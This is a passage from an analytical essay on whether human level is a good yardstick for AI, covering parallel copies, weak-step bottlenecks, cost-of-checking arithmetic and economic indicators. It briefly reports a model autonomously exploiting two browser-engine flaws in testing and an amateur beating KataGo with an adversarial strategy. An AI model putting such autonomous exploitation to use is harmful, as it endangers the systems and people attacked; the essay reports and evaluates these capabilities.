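The number of years a problem has been open is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, because it partly reflects how much attention the problem received. A question that few people cared about could stay open for a century and then take a good mathematician an afternoon. And if a machine's proof counts as superhuman only because no human has proved the result, it could lose that status once someone does, even though the proof hasn't changed.

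A criterion-referenced judgment avoids these problems. A proof checker accepts a correct proof regardless of how many people could have found it, and mathematicians can judge how much else follows from the result. Human-referenced scores are still needed to find out what else the system can do, because a proof about fluids is almost no evidence of whether the system that produced it can run a meeting.

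### Abilities that people don't have

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the fluid-flow proof in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of agent time, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. A human mathematician can't be copied 10,000 times to work in parallel.

*What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, lists other advantages of this kind. More computing power makes a system run faster, a copy keeps everything the original has learned, and developers can merge the knowledge of separate networks to transfer whole sets of skills. Lists of human abilities include none of these advantages because they are based largely on how people differ from one another, and no one can copy themselves.

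The AGI Score doesn't measure how many copies of a system can run at once. Two systems could have identical scores on all ten parts even if one can run as ten copies and the other as 10,000. A company that answers 10,000 calls at once would find the second far more useful. A scale that compares only the quality of the work also leaves out speed. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, but works faster. Such a scale would show no gain, even if he now finishes in a day what used to take a week.

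Scores for a single copy are still useful for deciding which jobs to give it. To measure what many copies can do together, testers would have to compare the group as a whole with a human team or company. The comparison needs a budget and a deadline as well as a task, because a large enough group of people can also do things no individual can.

### Weak abilities that limit use

The AGI Score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* connects this to a common complaint among ChatGPT users that they have to explain again what they discussed a few days earlier. The 30-point gain from other abilities doesn't fix this problem for a tutor who sees the same pupil every week.

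The arithmetic is simple when every step of a job has to succeed. Suppose a system completes three steps 95% of the time each and a fourth only 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the job in about 26% of attempts. Two improvements would raise its average by the same three points:

| | Three strong steps | Weak step | Average | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 95% | 30% | 79% | 26% |
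| Strong steps improve | 99% | 30% | 82% | 29% |
| Weak step improves | 95% | 42% | 82% | 36% |

Developers often start by improving abilities that are already strong, such as mathematics and programming, because answers there are easy to check. One model's scores can therefore differ widely between benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

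The lowest score matters most when the system has to work alone, and the average is less misleading if a person or another program can take over the weak step. In the example above, if a colleague always completed the fourth step, the success rate would rise from 26% to 86%, and improving the other three steps would then be worthwhile.

### Why human level can be the wrong threshold

Aguirre argues that there is no single human level for AI to reach, because people differ enormously at any kind of mental work. A system also needs only certain abilities to cause a particular effect, so even an agreed human level could be the wrong point at which to expect serious risks or economic changes to begin, as people often do.

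Cybersecurity is the clearest example. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. During testing, Astra found and exploited two such flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model can help an attacker break into a hospital's computers even if it can't do physical tasks such as hammering in a nail. OpenAI restricted these abilities to a small group of vetted users before anyone had settled whether Astra was AGI.

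A system may not need all the skills that people use for the same task. KataGo plays Go better than any professional, but in 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones, a plan that human players would have noticed. KataGo had overtaken the best players without acquiring this basic skill, and it would still have won almost every ordinary game against a human.

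Reaching human level may also change very little. If an AI system did a human researcher's work at the same speed and cost, a laboratory would gain about as much from it as from one new employee. The large effects people expect come from systems that are also cheap, fast or numerous.

Those effects could begin before AI can do the whole job. If AI does a share *s* of a research project in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project runs

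1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Research would therefore speed up dramatically while people were still doing part of it, although the last few tasks would hold it back more and more.

Cost can also make a system useful well below human reliability. Suppose a person charges *H* for a task. An AI attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the person has to redo every failed attempt, the expected cost of trying the AI first is c + k + (1 − p)H, which is less than H whenever

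c + k < pH.

If a person charges $100 for a task, an AI that costs $1 and succeeds only 40% of the time is worth trying as long as checking its work costs less than $39. But if checking costs as much as doing the task, even an AI that succeeds 95% of the time isn't worth trying. Whether an AI is worth trying therefore depends at least as much on the cost of checking as on how the AI compares with people. This calculation also assumes that the check catches every mistake, which is optimistic in law or medicine.

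Prices can change while measured ability stays the same. Live Science reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on general intelligence tests, although Artificial Analysis gave both models the same score. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A firm might switch models because of either difference, but neither shows how close a model is to human level.

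OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to *most* economically valuable work, but AI's economic effects may be concentrated in a few fields. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where advanced AI brings high returns. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 fields, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. This selection makes sense for predicting revenue, but a government worried about unemployment would also want to know about office clerks, who work in all the excluded sectors.

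Some economic indicators don't refer to human ability. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that real interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, because people would have less reason to save. Interest rates used this way measure what investors believe, and investors may be wrong about what AI can do.

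### What comparison with people does well

Comparisons with humans remain useful despite these failures. Most people can't interpret an index score of 150, but they know roughly what to expect from an AI that can do "four hours of a programmer's work" or is "better than nine lawyers out of ten". Aguirre argues that there is no single human level, but still uses labels such as "expert-competitive" because they mark points where AI's effects on society change.

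Comparing AI with people is also the natural way to find out which work it can take over. In an Epoch AI article, the author chose difficult tasks from their own job, including ones that need long-term planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. The author judged each result by whether they would use it in practice. One person's job is a tiny sample, and the author was judging AI that might replace them. But the tasks are real, and an employer could repeat the exercise with every member of a department.

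Human life also suggests tasks that AI developers might not think to test. A company that evaluates a chatbot one conversation at a time could easily miss that it remembers nothing a week later, whereas a list of human abilities would include memory from the start. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, used this kind of comparison to define AGI. He said in Scientific American's *Tests that AIs Often Fail and Humans Ace* that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot.

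Searching for such problems is an excellent way to find an AI's weaknesses. As a definition of AGI, though, Kamradt's proposal lets one unsolved problem outweigh everything else the AI can do. An AI that couldn't fold a sheet would not count as AGI, even if it ran hospitals, designed its own successors and proved theorems.
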